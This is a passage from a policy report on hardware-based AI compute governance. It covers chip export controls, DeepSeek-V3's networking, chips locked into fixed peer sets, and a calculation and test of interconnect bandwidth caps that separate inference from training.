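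Allen blames the first version of the rule. The government had expected NVIDIA to need years to design a chip for the Chinese market, but NVIDIA made the A800 by blowing fuses on finished A100s. Former officials told Allen that the administration understood by December 2022 that sales of these chips would defeat its policy, but it did not stop them until October 2023. He still thinks controls can slow China down if the United States prevents large-scale smuggling and Huawei does not produce a good enough alternative to NVIDIA's chips.

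Neither Allen nor Amodei defends the bandwidth cap itself. Allen considers it a mistake that the government later corrected, and Amodei's argument depends on how many chips China can get. V3 is therefore weak evidence against export controls in general, but fairly strong evidence that a mild cap on NVLink bandwidth doesn't stop a competent developer.

### How mild the cap was

The published settings make it possible to estimate how much V3's training depended on the fast network between servers. V3 represents each token as 7,168 numbers between layers. At three bytes per number for the round trip and four servers per token, one mixture-of-experts layer needs up to

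$$7{,}168 \times 3 \times 4 \approx 86{,}000 \text{ bytes per token}$$

V3 has 58 mixture-of-experts layers, and training passes through them forward and backward, so each token generates about 10 MB of traffic between servers. A training step covered about 63 million tokens, or roughly 31,000 per GPU. Each GPU therefore sent up to 300 GB to other servers in every step. Sending that much would take an InfiniBand card at least six seconds, and the whole step took 20 seconds.

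A one-gigabit line for each server would be 3,200 times slower than its eight InfiniBand cards combined. Sending the same data would take about five and a half hours per step, too long for DualPipe to overlap with a few seconds of computation. The limits in governance proposals are closer to this level than to the H800's.

A developer facing such a limit would change V3's layout, perhaps by fitting each copy of the model inside one pod so that only gradients travel between pods. V3 offers little evidence of how well that would work. Its gradients came to a few gigabytes per GPU in each step, compared with up to 300 GB of expert traffic, so DeepSeek did not need special methods to shrink them. Researchers who train over far slower links have concentrated on shrinking gradients.

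DeepSeek-V3's engineers changed the model itself to suit the network, even restricting which experts a token could use. Anyone who sets a bandwidth limit by measuring how badly existing models train under it should expect developers to design their next models around it too.

### What DeepSeek has used since

In 2026 DeepSeek has moved towards Chinese chips, whose links American export rules do not cap. In April it released a preview of V4 adapted to Huawei's hardware. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*, Huawei said its chips were used for some of the training. DeepSeek has acknowledged using NVIDIA chips but has not said whether they were subject to export bans.

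*Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reported in June that a team led by Huawei had post-trained the full V4 on about 1,000 of its Ascend 910C chips, a claim that comes from the Shenzhen city government. Post-training takes much less compute than pre-training, and for V3 it used 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU-hours. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) covered the same work and noted that Chinese chipmakers do well at inference but still struggle with training.

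At the end of September, DeepSeek published Ascend versions of several of its software libraries, including DeepEP, which handles the expert traffic described above. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, say that DeepSeek cannot buy the computing power it needs, and they expect it to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. DeepSeek may train its next model on Huawei chips before then. In November, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relayed a Chinese newspaper report, based on unnamed industry sources, that DeepSeek intends to train V5 on Ascend chips.

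## Locking chips into a fixed group of peers

The 2022 export rule capped the speed of each chip's links but not the number of chips that could work together. A fixed set would cap the size of the group instead. The manufacturer decides before the sale which chips belong to the set, and those chips exchange data at full speed. Data passing between them and other machines has to use a slow link.

### An exemption for chips that stay apart

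The US government outlined the idea in October 2023. In the same document that dropped the bandwidth threshold, BIS asked the public for technical ways to stop controlled chips from working together in large numbers. As an incentive, it said products with an adequate limit could be exempt from category 3A090 and from 4A090, which covers the computers and assemblies that contain such chips.

The document's example was a product combining accelerators, ordinary processors (CPUs) and network cards. Up to 256 accelerators might share fast links, while the product as a whole could exchange data with the outside at no more than 1 GB/s in at least one direction. BIS thought this could prevent the training of large models "with capabilities of concern" and still allow training at a small or medium scale. It asked for designs that would be hard to circumvent, and for comments on their cost, timeline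 and demand.

*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, published by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND in January 2024, describes a mechanism called Fixed Set, a pod of pre-authorised chips with high bandwidth inside the pod and restricted bandwidth outside it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of such proposals, notes that the RAND paper also describes "offline licensing", under which a GPU drops to 1% of its computing speed when its licence expires. Unlike Fixed Set, offline licensing controls how long a chip works at full speed rather than which other chips it works with.

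Kulp returned to the idea in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which grew out of a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. Much of the engineering detail below comes from that paper.

The 2023 example would be much stricter if the 1 GB/s limit applied to the whole set than if it applied to each chip. BIS's wording applies it to the whole set. At that speed, the gradient of a trillion-weight model, about 2 TB, would take 33 minutes to leave the set, while a normal training step takes around ten seconds. Ansari's summary refers to "inter-chip communication" outside the pod, which a reader could take to mean 1 GB/s for each chip. A set of 256 chips could then send 256 GB/s and the same gradient would leave in eight seconds, so a regulation with that ambiguity might be much weaker than its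 drafters intended.

The limit needs to apply only "in at least one of the input or output direction." Averaging gradients needs traffic both ways, so slowing only the outgoing side still slows the exchange. The incoming side can stay fast, so the owner can load a new model's weights without waiting half an hour.

None of the later export rules described above contains such an exemption. Under the November 2026 rule on data centres, three sets of 256 H100s serving Chinese companies from one site would exceed the threshold even if the sets could barely communicate with each other.

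Advocates have meanwhile offered chipmakers less. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) asked the Commerce Department to define security features that would protect exported hardware from new restrictions. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy proposal that lists fixed sets as a possible mechanism, would keep all existing controls and extend them to less secure chips. Under either plan, a company would build the hardware to keep its current customers, whereas the 2023 question had offered a way to regain lost ones. The newer incentive works only if chipmakers believe that the threatened restrictions will come.

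### Counting connections or naming peers

Sastry and colleagues, whose survey appeared a month after the RAND report, refer more loosely to physical limits on chip-to-chip networking. Taken literally, this could mean giving a chip few connectors. Such a chip would store no secrets, and software could not add more connectors, but the chip could not distinguish one neighbouring chip from another.

This is a serious gap, because a large cluster does not require each chip to have many neighbours. One standard way to average gradients is to arrange the chips in a ring. Each chip cuts its gradient into pieces and passes them to the next chip, which adds its own numbers and passes on the sums. After two trips round the ring, every chip has the complete total. Each chip needs fast connections to only two others, whether the ring has eight chips or 8,000. Capping the number of connectors would therefore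 not cap the size of the cluster unless the manufacturer also sealed all the fast connections inside one box.

In a fixed set, every chip holds the same list of members and has no fast connection to any chip not on the list, so an owner can't extend the group link by link. The drawback is that the chips' fast connections could reach outsiders if someone unlocked them, so the scheme depends on secrets stored in hardware that the owner possesses and can take apart.

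### From the factory to the data centre

Suppose the fixed group is a rack of 72 GPUs. The manufacturer first gives each GPU a pair of digital keys. The private key stays in the root of trust, a protected part of the chip, and the manufacturer records the public key. The GPU can sign a message with its private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature came from that GPU.

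The manufacturer then writes the 72 public keys, which form the approved list, into the root of trust of every GPU in the rack. Each time the GPU starts, the root of trust also checks the firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip and its links, because an owner could otherwise install firmware that ignores the list. O'Gara and colleagues would also have the chips test for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or extra chips attached to the pod, and stop working if a test fails.

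When two GPUs connect, each sends the other a random number. Each GPU signs the number it receives and sends it back, and the other checks the signature against the public keys on its list. Because the number is different each time, a recording of an earlier reply won't pass. If both signatures match, the link opens at full speed.

After two approved GPUs have identified each other, someone could still connect a different chip in place of one of them. The GPUs therefore agree on a temporary key during the same exchange and use it to encrypt everything they send over the link. An outside chip might receive the data but could not read it.

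In the version O'Gara and colleagues suggest, encryption enforces the limit. Each chip encrypts all its outgoing interconnect traffic, so whoever controls the decryption keys controls how many chips can work together. O'Gara and colleagues credit *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) with an earlier discussion of using encrypted links to limit the number of connected GPUs.

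Petrie and colleagues propose adding a mechanism to accelerators that could enforce many kinds of rules. In one design that Ansari describes, a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure sits between the AI chip and everything else, encrypting and authenticating the data that passes through. The approved list could be one of the rules it enforces. Nobody has yet published figures for the resulting slowdown. On a Rubin GPU, the processor would have to handle more than a terabyte per second in each direction from NVLink alone.

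Traffic to any device that fails the check takes the slow path. An engineer could limit a whole set's outside traffic to 1 GB/s by sending it through one gateway that counts the bytes, or by giving each GPU a quota, which would be about 14 MB/s each for 72 GPUs. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a 72-GPU pod serving a 671-billion-weight model needs only about 1.4 MB/s in total for its text, a tenth of a single GPU's quota. A regulator could therefore set the limit far below 1 GB/s without text users noticing.

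### What chips sold in 2026 already contain

Much of the technology for identifying chips already exists. According to the RAND report, as Ansari summarises it, NVIDIA fuses identity keys into each H100 during manufacture. When the H100 starts, it also checks that its firmware has a valid signature, and it can produce signed reports about its state. These features support confidential computing, which protects a customer's data and models from the company that operates the data centre.

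Encryption has spread more slowly. The H100 has dedicated hardware to encrypt its PCIe traffic with AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also reveals whether anyone has altered the data. It has no such hardware for NVLink, but O'Gara and colleagues expected later chips to include it because customers who spread confidential work over several GPUs would need it. They suggested that, without it, chips could challenge one another at random intervals to prove their identity, though this would be less secure.

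NVIDIA lists NVLink encryption as a feature of its two later generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and advertises that Vera Rubin protects the CPUs, GPUs and NVLink connections across the whole rack. Ansari describes confidential computing as limited to single GPUs, but relies on a 2024 source that NVIDIA's products have since made outdated.

Using encrypted NVLink would save a designer from building the most demanding circuitry, a cipher that keeps pace with terabytes per second. It would not by itself create a fixed set of GPUs, because confidential computing protects the customer's data from outsiders and lets the customer choose which GPUs share a key. A fixed set must withhold keys from GPUs that the owner wants to connect, so it has to resist an owner who has the machine on site and years to study it.

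| Part of the design | In NVIDIA products by 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity key | In each H100 from manufacture | None for GPUs; other devices in the set need one too |
| Firmware check | At each start | Public evidence that it withstands an owner with a good laboratory |
| Encrypted links | PCIe on the H100; NVLink on later generations, according to NVIDIA | Keys that work only between members of a set |
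| Approved list | None | The list itself, and a secure way to write it |
| Slow path to outsiders | None | A speed limit that the owner cannot lift |

### A cap that an authority can change

O'Gara and colleagues describe an adjustable cap as an alternative to a fixed set. Each chip has a cryptographic identity, as before, but no predetermined peers. It checks the identity of every chip that connects to it and stops accepting new ones at a set number. Only a trusted body, such as a regulator, can authorise a change to that number. The chips periodically check for changes, and if the cap has fallen, they limit or shut down communication with some of their peers.

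This would suit manufacturers and data centres better than a fixed set, which cannot be changed after the sale. A factory could make one product for every customer without knowing which chips would be used together, and a technician could replace a broken GPU with any other authorised one. A regulator could raise the cap for a customer with permission to train large models, or for everyone once such models no longer caused concern.

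An adjustable cap needs a channel for changing the number, which gives attackers a new target. Anyone who forged the regulator's orders or stole its signing key could raise the cap on every chip that accepted those orders, whereas breaking the lock on one fixed set affects only the chips in that set. O'Gara and colleagues ask whether designers can make such caps adjustable without leaving a gap that even moderately resourced actors could exploit, but they leave the question open.

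Lowering the cap is also awkward, because a chip that its owner keeps off the network never receives the order. The regulator could issue permits that expire, with chips falling back to a small cap unless their permits are renewed. But a failure at the regulator's end would then break up legitimate clusters, and buyers would depend on the regulator for as long as they used the chips.

Ansari thinks the main objection to chips that can be disabled remotely is political, because control over them gives one party leverage that many states would reject. An adjustable cap invites a milder form of the same objection. Some proposals would require all or most of a group of governments to agree before certain operations could proceed. A fixed set of peers avoids the objection because the seller keeps no power over the set after delivery, which could make the chips easier to sell to a wary foreign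 government.

O'Gara and colleagues define the cap in two ways, as a limit on the total number of interconnected chips and as a limit on how many chips each one may communicate with. The second limit doesn't prevent large clusters, because 8,000 chips with two peers each can still average their gradients in a ring. To enforce the first, the regulator could issue one encryption key per group, give it to no more than the permitted number of chips, and allow each chip to hold only one group's key at a time. No chip could then link two groups at full speed, and each group's membership would stay fixed unless the regulator changed it.

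### Broken chips and proof of an intact set

Data centres routinely replace hardware, but O'Gara and colleagues warn that AI chips in large clusters fail at a non-negligible rate and that replacing them may be particularly hard in fixed sets. At an illustrative failure rate of 5%, a set of 72 GPUs would lose three or four each year and a set of 256 about 13. If nobody could change the list of chips in a set, the set would shrink until the owner scrapped it.

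A manufacturer could put spare GPUs on the list from the beginning, but the owner could use them immediately, so a regulator would have to count them towards the size of the set.

The manufacturer could also authorise a swap by sending the set a signed order that replaces the dead GPU's key with the new one's. If the removed GPU still works, an owner might apply the order to only some of the others to try to keep both chips in use. Giving the list of keys a version number that can only go up would prevent this if each GPU rejected any partner with an older list than its own. O'Gara and colleagues include such counters among the components that hardware mechanisms could use.

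Allowing swaps brings back part of the adjustable cap's weakness, since somebody now holds a key that can edit the list. A stolen key would do less damage, though, if the GPUs accepted only a few one-for-one swaps per year, because a forged order could then change which chips are in the group but not how many.

A government that had allowed the export of a sealed set would also want proof that it was still sealed. The usual tool is attestation, in which the root of trust signs a record of the firmware the chip is running and a verifier elsewhere compares it with the expected record. For a rack of 72 chips, the verifier would need 72 such records with identical peer lists. O'Gara and colleagues list doing this remotely for a complete set as another open problem.

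Even perfect signatures, which could show that the listed GPUs run approved firmware, could not rule out another route for data out of the rack. Sarbakysh and Moskvin face the same problem with their software monitor, where the owner has to demonstrate that the monitor covers every link between servers and that nobody has altered its figures. Cryptography helps show that the figures are unaltered, but confirming that every link is covered may require an inspector to look at the cables.

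Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident instead of impossible, following the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify that states have not diverted nuclear material. For a fixed set, this would mean accepting that a state laboratory might open some chips but ensuring that an inspector would notice.

That standard is demanding here because a few compromised chips could do a lot of damage. O'Gara and colleagues point out that they could carry averaged gradients between sets. Under a scheme such as offline licensing, an attacker would have to defeat every chip separately. The fixed set is better than such a scheme only if breaking even one chip is very expensive or very easy to detect.

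### Routes around the boundary

No single component is naturally placed to count all the chips in a cluster. A server's CPU has information about its own PCIe devices and network ports, and a switch has information about the equipment plugged into it. NVIDIA's management software covers much more of the cluster, but the owner runs it and could falsify its reports. O'Gara and colleagues think it may be the easiest solution when the operator is cooperative, but doubt that it could securely enforce a limit on anyone else.

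With encrypted links, each GPU only has to check whether the device at the other end is on its list. If every GPU in the set does this, the group can't grow beyond the list, and nobody has to map the network.

Encryption also eases the problem of mixed suppliers. Data centres connect their chips in different patterns, using equipment from several makers, each with its own management tool, so a limit written for one maker's software may not work with another's. If the GPUs encrypt data before it leaves them, any switch can forward it. However, some switches, including NVIDIA's newest NVLink switches, also do calculations on the data in transit. They cannot do this with ordinary encryption unless they have a key, so they would have to belong to the set too. Another solution is to sell the set as a finished rack from one manufacturer, which leaves the buyer less choice of supplier.

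The hardest route to close runs through the host processor, the CPU that manages each server. A GPU could send data over PCIe to its host, which could forward it over an ordinary network to the host of a GPU in another set. O'Gara and colleagues expect this to be slower than direct links and suggest adding delay to PCIe as a further deterrent. Delay is a poor defence against the exchange of gradients because they travel in bulk. Waiting a tenth of a second before a ten-second transfer adds only 1% to the total time. Bandwidth matters far more, and an H100's PCIe connection can carry 64 GB/s in each direction, 64 times what BIS's example allows for the whole set.

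The 2023 example avoids this problem by including the CPUs and network cards in the set. A GPU and its host could communicate freely, and the cap would apply where data leaves the product. Each of those devices would then need its own identity key and root of trust, which CPU and network-card makers would have to supply. An attacker would also have more kinds of device to target.

Encrypting the traffic between GPUs would stop only part of the relay. A host could carry the encrypted data, but no GPU in another set could decrypt it. However, the host must be able to read a model's answers, and a GPU that can send its host readable text can also send it readable gradients. The design therefore needs both encryption between peers and a speed limit on readable output, because either alone would leave enough bandwidth to train a model across sets.

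### A "speculative" rating

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D, or speculative. Ansari considers on-chip networking limits speculative, meaning they have no clear path to implementation. Hardware off-switches and on-chip compute meters, which nobody has built for governance either, rank one step higher, as requiring R&D. Ansari rates limits on cluster size as near-term when the surrounding infrastructure enforces them.

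The review gives three reasons. The fixed set depends on a speed limit that does not exist. No one had published a quantitative analysis of which threshold would stop frontier training while sparing legitimate high-performance computing. Methods for training over slow links were also advancing quickly, which made the long-term value of a limit doubtful. Only the first reason is about whether engineers can build the mechanism, while the other two are good reasons to doubt that it would be worth building.

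On feasibility alone, the rating looks a step too low. The fixed set fits "requires R&D", which the scale reserves for designs that are technically plausible but lack a working prototype. BIS and O'Gara and colleagues outline how it would work, and chips on sale contain several of its parts. Ansari chose the more conservative rating wherever sources disagreed and relied on published work, some of it older than encrypted NVLink.

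All existing prototypes work outside the GPU. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used software to monitor the traffic between two servers, and call their version "trivially spoofable" because the owner controls the machines that run it. They also mention a 2026 prototype by Amodo that limits bandwidth with data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors. These projects support the near-term rating for external limits, but neither gives a GPU a list of approved peers.

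Deploying fixed sets would also take time. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take four more years before enough of the new chips were in use. A fixed set might take less time to develop because it could reuse encryption that already ships, but it would probably spread no faster. GPUs sold without a peer list would stay in service for years, and their owners could still join them into clusters of any size.

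## Calculating a bandwidth limit and testing it

A government that wants pods to be able to serve models but not train together has to choose the size of a pod and the bandwidth across its border. BIS's 2023 example was a pod of 256 accelerators with a limit of 1 GB/s. A year later, Scher and Thiergart calculated a limit 8,000 times lower, 1 megabit per second (Mb/s) in each direction for a pod of 128 chips, and published every step of the calculation. In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin made a shorter calculation for a larger model, then measured the traffic of real training and inference jobs.

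The bandwidth cap must be high enough for prompts and answers to enter and leave the group of chips without delay during inference, but low enough to make training so slow that it deters developers. Such a cap is possible only if there is a wide gap between the lowest bandwidth that inference needs and the highest that still deters training.

These two calculations partly address Ansari's complaint that nobody had analysed which threshold to choose. They compare training with inference but leave out scientific work such as weather simulation, which also runs on these chips.

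### Choosing the size of the pod

Scher and Thiergart base their example on Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's model with 405 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 810 GB. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, so serving the model at this precision takes at least ten or eleven chips. Larger pods are more efficient because they can use more tensor parallelism, and Scher and Thiergart suggest around 128 chips. Meta also used 128 GPUs for each copy of the model during most of its pre-training.

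A pod of that size can hold a complete copy of the model being trained, so the cap limits training only by slowing data exchange between copies. Each step of Meta's run processed about 16 million tokens, enough work for roughly 120 such pods.

A regulator could also choose much smaller pods. A data centre with four-chip pods could show that it was not even serving very large models efficiently, let alone training them.

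Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a way to check that data centres are not secretly training models larger than the current frontier during an agreed slowdown. Each pod would have only the machines needed to serve models up to a fixed maximum size with reasonable efficiency. The pod's memory and fast storage would be restricted, as well as its outside bandwidth.

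That rule would give larger pods than the Llama example. Lucid Computing's example model has an estimated 6 trillion weights, or 12 TB at two bytes each, which is more than the roughly 10 TB of memory in 128 H100s. The regulator would also have to decide in advance how large a model people may run.

### What training and inference each send

To average gradients at every step, a pod needs bandwidth equal to the gradient's size divided by the step's duration. Scher and Thiergart assume two bytes per gradient entry for Llama, which gives about 810 GB in each direction.

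They calculate the length of the step from the amount of arithmetic. Each pod reads 131,072 tokens per step. Training takes about six operations per token per weight, and they assume that each H100 achieves 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of its peak:

$$t_{\text{step}} = \frac{6 \times 131{,}072 \times 405 \times 10^9}{128 \times 400 \times 10^{12}} \approx 6.2 \text{ seconds}$$

Dividing 810 GB by 6.2 seconds gives 131 GB/s in each direction. At this pace the whole run would last 70 days, which Scher and Thiergart consider close enough to the roughly 60 days Meta reported.

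For inference, the bandwidth estimate is based on the size of the text itself. Llama's vocabulary has 128,000 entries, so 17 bits are enough to identify any token. Meta reported that 16 GPUs could read about 5,000 prompt tokens per second. At that rate, 128 GPUs would read 40,000 tokens per second, or 85 KB/s. Writing answers is about five times slower and would need only 17 KB/s. The estimate uses the higher figure, which assumes that the pod only reads prompts.

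Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference. The inference figure is less certain than the training figure because large pods may handle more tokens per GPU than small ones. Scher and Thiergart call this a major source of error and found little public data on large inference clusters.

### From 131 GB/s to one megabit

If developers used Meta's methods, a regulator could make training 100 times slower by capping each pod at 1.3 GB/s, which is close to BIS's example. Scher and Thiergart instead assume that a developer evading the cap would synchronise the pods 100 times less often and compress each exchange by a factor of 100. Each pod would then send 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s.

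The two factors come from separate experiments. The reduction in frequency was tested on models with at most about a billion weights, and the compression was tested in fine-tuning. The paper acknowledges that multiplying the factors is imprecise, but says a combined saving of 10,000 times is probably achievable.

The limit is a hundredth of 13.1 MB/s, or 131 KB/s, rounded to 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s). That is about 1.5 times the 85 KB/s that inference needs. An ordinary Ethernet cable carries at least 1,000 times the limit, so a data centre could not enforce it by fitting slower standard cables.

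Under this cap, chips would spend more than 99% of their time waiting for the network, so any reduction in traffic would speed up training almost in proportion. In a normal cluster, they spend little time waiting, so even sending 10,000 times less data would barely speed up training.

Ansari cites a warning by Ramiah and colleagues that networking restrictions are of increasingly questionable value because training can now work with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. A hundredfold saving would reduce the requirement in the Llama example to 1.3 GB/s, so a developer could train under BIS's cap at only a slightly reduced speed. Under a 1 Mb/s cap, the run would still need about 10,000 times the allowed bandwidth. The warning is therefore a strong objection to caps measured in gigabytes per second, but a much weaker one to caps measured in megabits per second.

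The target of a 100-fold slowdown is a judgement about deterrence. It would stretch a 70-day run to about 19 years. A tenfold slowdown would stretch the same run to about two years, which would not necessarily deter a state willing to wait that long.

Scher and Thiergart also test the cap against a developer who avoids averaging gradients. The developer claims that 128 pods are serving users, but runs them as consecutive pipeline stages of one very large model. To keep traffic low, the model represents each token between stages as 5,000 two-byte numbers. Each token still needs 10 KB in each direction, so the cap allows 12.5 tokens per second. Even with hundredfold compression, the rate would be 1,250 tokens per second, compared with 2.6 million for Meta's run.

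This calculation gives a larger margin than the one for data parallelism, but pipeline traffic grows more slowly as models get bigger. The data per token depends on layer width, which increases more slowly than the number of weights. Better compression of the data between stages would also narrow the margin.

### Getting the model into the pod

At 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s), loading Llama's weights would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose network equipment with a physical switch between 1 Mb/s and a normal speed such as 400 Gb/s. A pod could use the fast setting occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours, and inspectors and cameras could check the switch's position.

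A developer could try to use the same window for training. At 400 Gb/s, an 810 GB exchange takes about 16 seconds. But a pod would complete about 28,000 training steps between windows, and the experiments behind the 100-times estimate covered at most 500 steps between exchanges. Training with such rare synchronisation would probably work badly, though nobody seems to have tested it at this scale.

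The regulator could reduce the risk by opening only the incoming direction, as BIS's 2023 wording would allow. Scher and Thiergart recommend separate limits for each direction, matched to the operator's claimed workload. A pod that generates long answers sends them slowly, so its outgoing cap could be especially strict.

### A larger model in 2026

Sarbakysh and Moskvin use DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, as V3 does. They assume two bytes per gradient entry, a ten-second step, and an inference pod of 72 GPUs that each handle 10,000 tokens per second at two bytes per token. The table compares their figures with the Llama example and counts training traffic in one direction only.

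| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pod | 128 H100s | 72 GPUs |
| Gradient per step | 810 GB | 1,342 GB |
| Length of a step | 6.2 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Training traffic | 131 GB/s | 134 GB/s |
| Tokens per GPU per second | 312 | 10,000 |
| Inference traffic | 85 KB/s | 1.4 MB/s |
| Training traffic divided by inference traffic | 1.5 million | 93,000 |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate their ratio of 100,000 slightly differently. They add both directions of training traffic to get about 260 GB/s, then round this to 100 GB/s and the inference figure to 1 MB/s. Without rounding, the two-way ratio would be about 186,000. They present these numbers as orders of magnitude, and the rounding does not affect their argument.

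The training figures are almost identical, so nearly all the difference between the two ratios comes from inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume 32 times as many tokens per GPU, largely because chips have improved and a mixture-of-experts model does far less arithmetic per token.

The rate of 10,000 tokens per second is realistic but near the top of the range. SemiAnalysis has measured R1 on NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks at about 1,000 tokens per second per GPU when each user receives text quickly. Its figures per megawatt imply about eleven times that rate when the rack serves many users slowly. According to SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, the tests use 1,024 tokens of prompt and 1,024 of answer and count both toward the rate. Of the 1.4 MB/s, about 0.7 MB/s would therefore enter the pod and the same amount would leave it.

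This estimate covers only text. Some operators run prefill and decode on different groups of chips. If those groups were in separate pods, the KV cache would also have to cross the pod border, which would take far more bandwidth than the text.

### Which assumptions matter most

For a model that uses all its weights for every token, the size of the model cancels out of the training calculation. A larger model has a proportionately larger gradient, but each step also takes proportionately longer. The bandwidth *B* that a pod needs is

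$$B = \frac{b \times F}{6 \times T}$$

where *b* is the number of bytes per gradient entry, *F* is the pod's actual computing speed in operations per second, and *T* is the number of tokens it reads per step. Faster chips therefore need more bandwidth to train at full speed. A developer can also halve the requirement by giving each pod twice as much text per step, although very large batches eventually become an inefficient way to train.

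The formula underestimates the bandwidth needed by mixture-of-experts models, because their gradients cover all the weights although each token uses only some of them. V3 uses about one in 18 of its weights for each token, so at the same chip speed and amount of text per pod it would need about 18 times as much bandwidth as the formula gives. Sarbakysh and Moskvin avoid this problem by assuming the step length instead of deriving it.

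Starting from the 93,000-fold gap in the R1 example, these changes would have the following effects:

| Change | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Pods synchronise every 100 steps | 100 times smaller |
| Developers compress each exchange 100 times | 100 times smaller |
| A step takes 20 seconds, as in V3's training | 2 times smaller |
| Each GPU handles 1,000 tokens per second | 10 times larger |
| Operators compress text to one bit per token | 16 times larger |

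The training method matters far more than any other factor. If a developer achieved both hundredfold savings, training R1 would need about 13 MB/s per pod, only nine times the traffic of a pod serving text at full speed. A cap of 1.4 MB/s would slow that training run ninefold without slowing text serving. A cap low enough to slow the run 100-fold would limit the pod to a tenth of its peak text traffic.

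The 1 Mb/s limit that Scher and Thiergart calculated for Llama would be too strict for a busy rack in 2026. It could work for pods that give each user fast replies, since they would need about 144 KB/s, half in each direction. Compressing the text would help more. Scher and Thiergart think it could probably shrink to less than one bit per token, which would reduce the traffic of a rack at full speed to 90 KB/s or less, but the pod and the system outside it would both have to do extra computing.

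### A test on four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the difference in traffic on two rented servers, or nodes, each with two NVIDIA A100s. Each node represented a pod. The GPUs within a node communicated over PCIe, without NVLink, at about 32 GB/s in each direction. A 100 Gb/s Ethernet link connected the nodes and could carry 12.5 GB/s each way.

The test used two training jobs, each run across both nodes. One fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, for 400 steps on a public collection of web text. The other fine-tuned a small mixture-of-experts model from the Mixtral family. Both jobs split the model's weights over all four GPUs, so the nodes had to exchange weights as well as gradients at every step.

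The inference tests used Llama 2 70B to write answers of up to 1,024 tokens, Stable Diffusion XL to make images from captions, and Wan2.2 to make video clips of about five seconds. A small program on each node counted the bytes the node sent and received and reported the counts every 15 seconds. The analysis usually used five-minute averages.

Both training jobs averaged 2 to 3 GB/s between the nodes, while text inference averaged about 10 KB/s with short spikes as requests arrived. In another comparison, the measured rates were 1 GB/s for training and 10 KB/s for inference, the same 100,000-fold ratio as in the calculation.

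The agreement is partly coincidence. Inference traffic depends on the number of requests, and the comparison of text, images and video used only one request every two seconds. The paper's estimate for a busy 72-GPU pod is more than 100 times the measured 10 KB/s. The experiment clearly shows that the two kinds of work have different traffic patterns, but it gives little evidence of how wide the gap would be in a commercial data centre.

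Images came closest to the researchers' proposed limit of 1 MB/s, with traffic peaking at about 700 KB/s at one request every two seconds. If the peaks grew in proportion to the number of requests, a pod making two images per second would need 2.8 MB/s. Video caused less traffic because each clip takes so much computing that there are long gaps between transfers.

Image and video traffic both stayed far below training traffic, but a cap tight enough to slow low-communication training could still block a busy image service. Scher and Thiergart had already suggested either restricting many pods to text, with extra oversight for the rest, or limiting only the data a pod sends out, so that models could still take in images and video but would answer in text.

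### The proposed limits

After looking at the measurements, Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose a threshold of 1 MB/s (8 Mb/s) between the nodes, eight times the limit in the Llama example. They also set an alert for any node that transfers more than 2 GB in an hour.

They describe the thresholds as specific to their models and cluster, and their estimate for a busy rack shows why. At 1.4 MB/s, or about 5 GB per hour, the rack would exceed a limit of 1 MB/s if the limit counted both directions together, but not if it applied to each direction separately and prompts and answers were of similar length.

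Under the proposed procedure, an auditor would start from a default limit of 1 to 10 Mb/s, and a developer who could show unusually high inference traffic could negotiate a different one. The developer would install the auditor's monitoring software, and the auditor would check the software's reports.

Loading a model exceeded the limit even in the small test. The Llama model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at two bytes per weight, and loading it at 1 MB/s would take about 39 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest measuring traffic over a longer period, allowing rare bursts, or sending the weights through a server that the auditor trusts, which would check them before passing them on.

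### Detection and prevention

The researchers also tried to get a training job past their monitor with DiLoCo, a low-communication training method. Each node trained alone for 500 steps between synchronisations. Total traffic fell from more than 10 TB in the ordinary run to about 100 GB, and the steady 2 GB/s was replaced by occasional bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s with no traffic between them. The alert still flagged the bursts, which were at least 150 times the threshold.

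This was an easy case for the alert because the developer did not try to hide the bursts. Someone who knew the rules could spread the same 100 GB evenly at 0.5 MB/s, below both thresholds, which would take about 56 hours. The ordinary run, at 2 to 3 GB/s, would have taken an hour or an hour and a half. An accurate alert therefore works much like a cap for a developer determined to stay undetected, slowing the training without stopping it.

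A hard cap would have a similar effect without anyone monitoring it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that a 1 MB/s cap would keep the forbidden runs from finishing in a reasonable time, but they report no training run under such a cap. The arithmetic supports this for ordinary training, where a single gradient of the 8-billion-weight model would take about four and a half hours to send. But the DiLoCo run's 100 GB would take about 28 hours to send, slowing the run by a factor of roughly 20 to 30, well short of the target of 100.

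If the threshold is set too low, an alert makes an honest company explain itself, while a cap delays service to its customers. A regulator could reasonably start with alerts, collect data on normal traffic, and impose a cap later.

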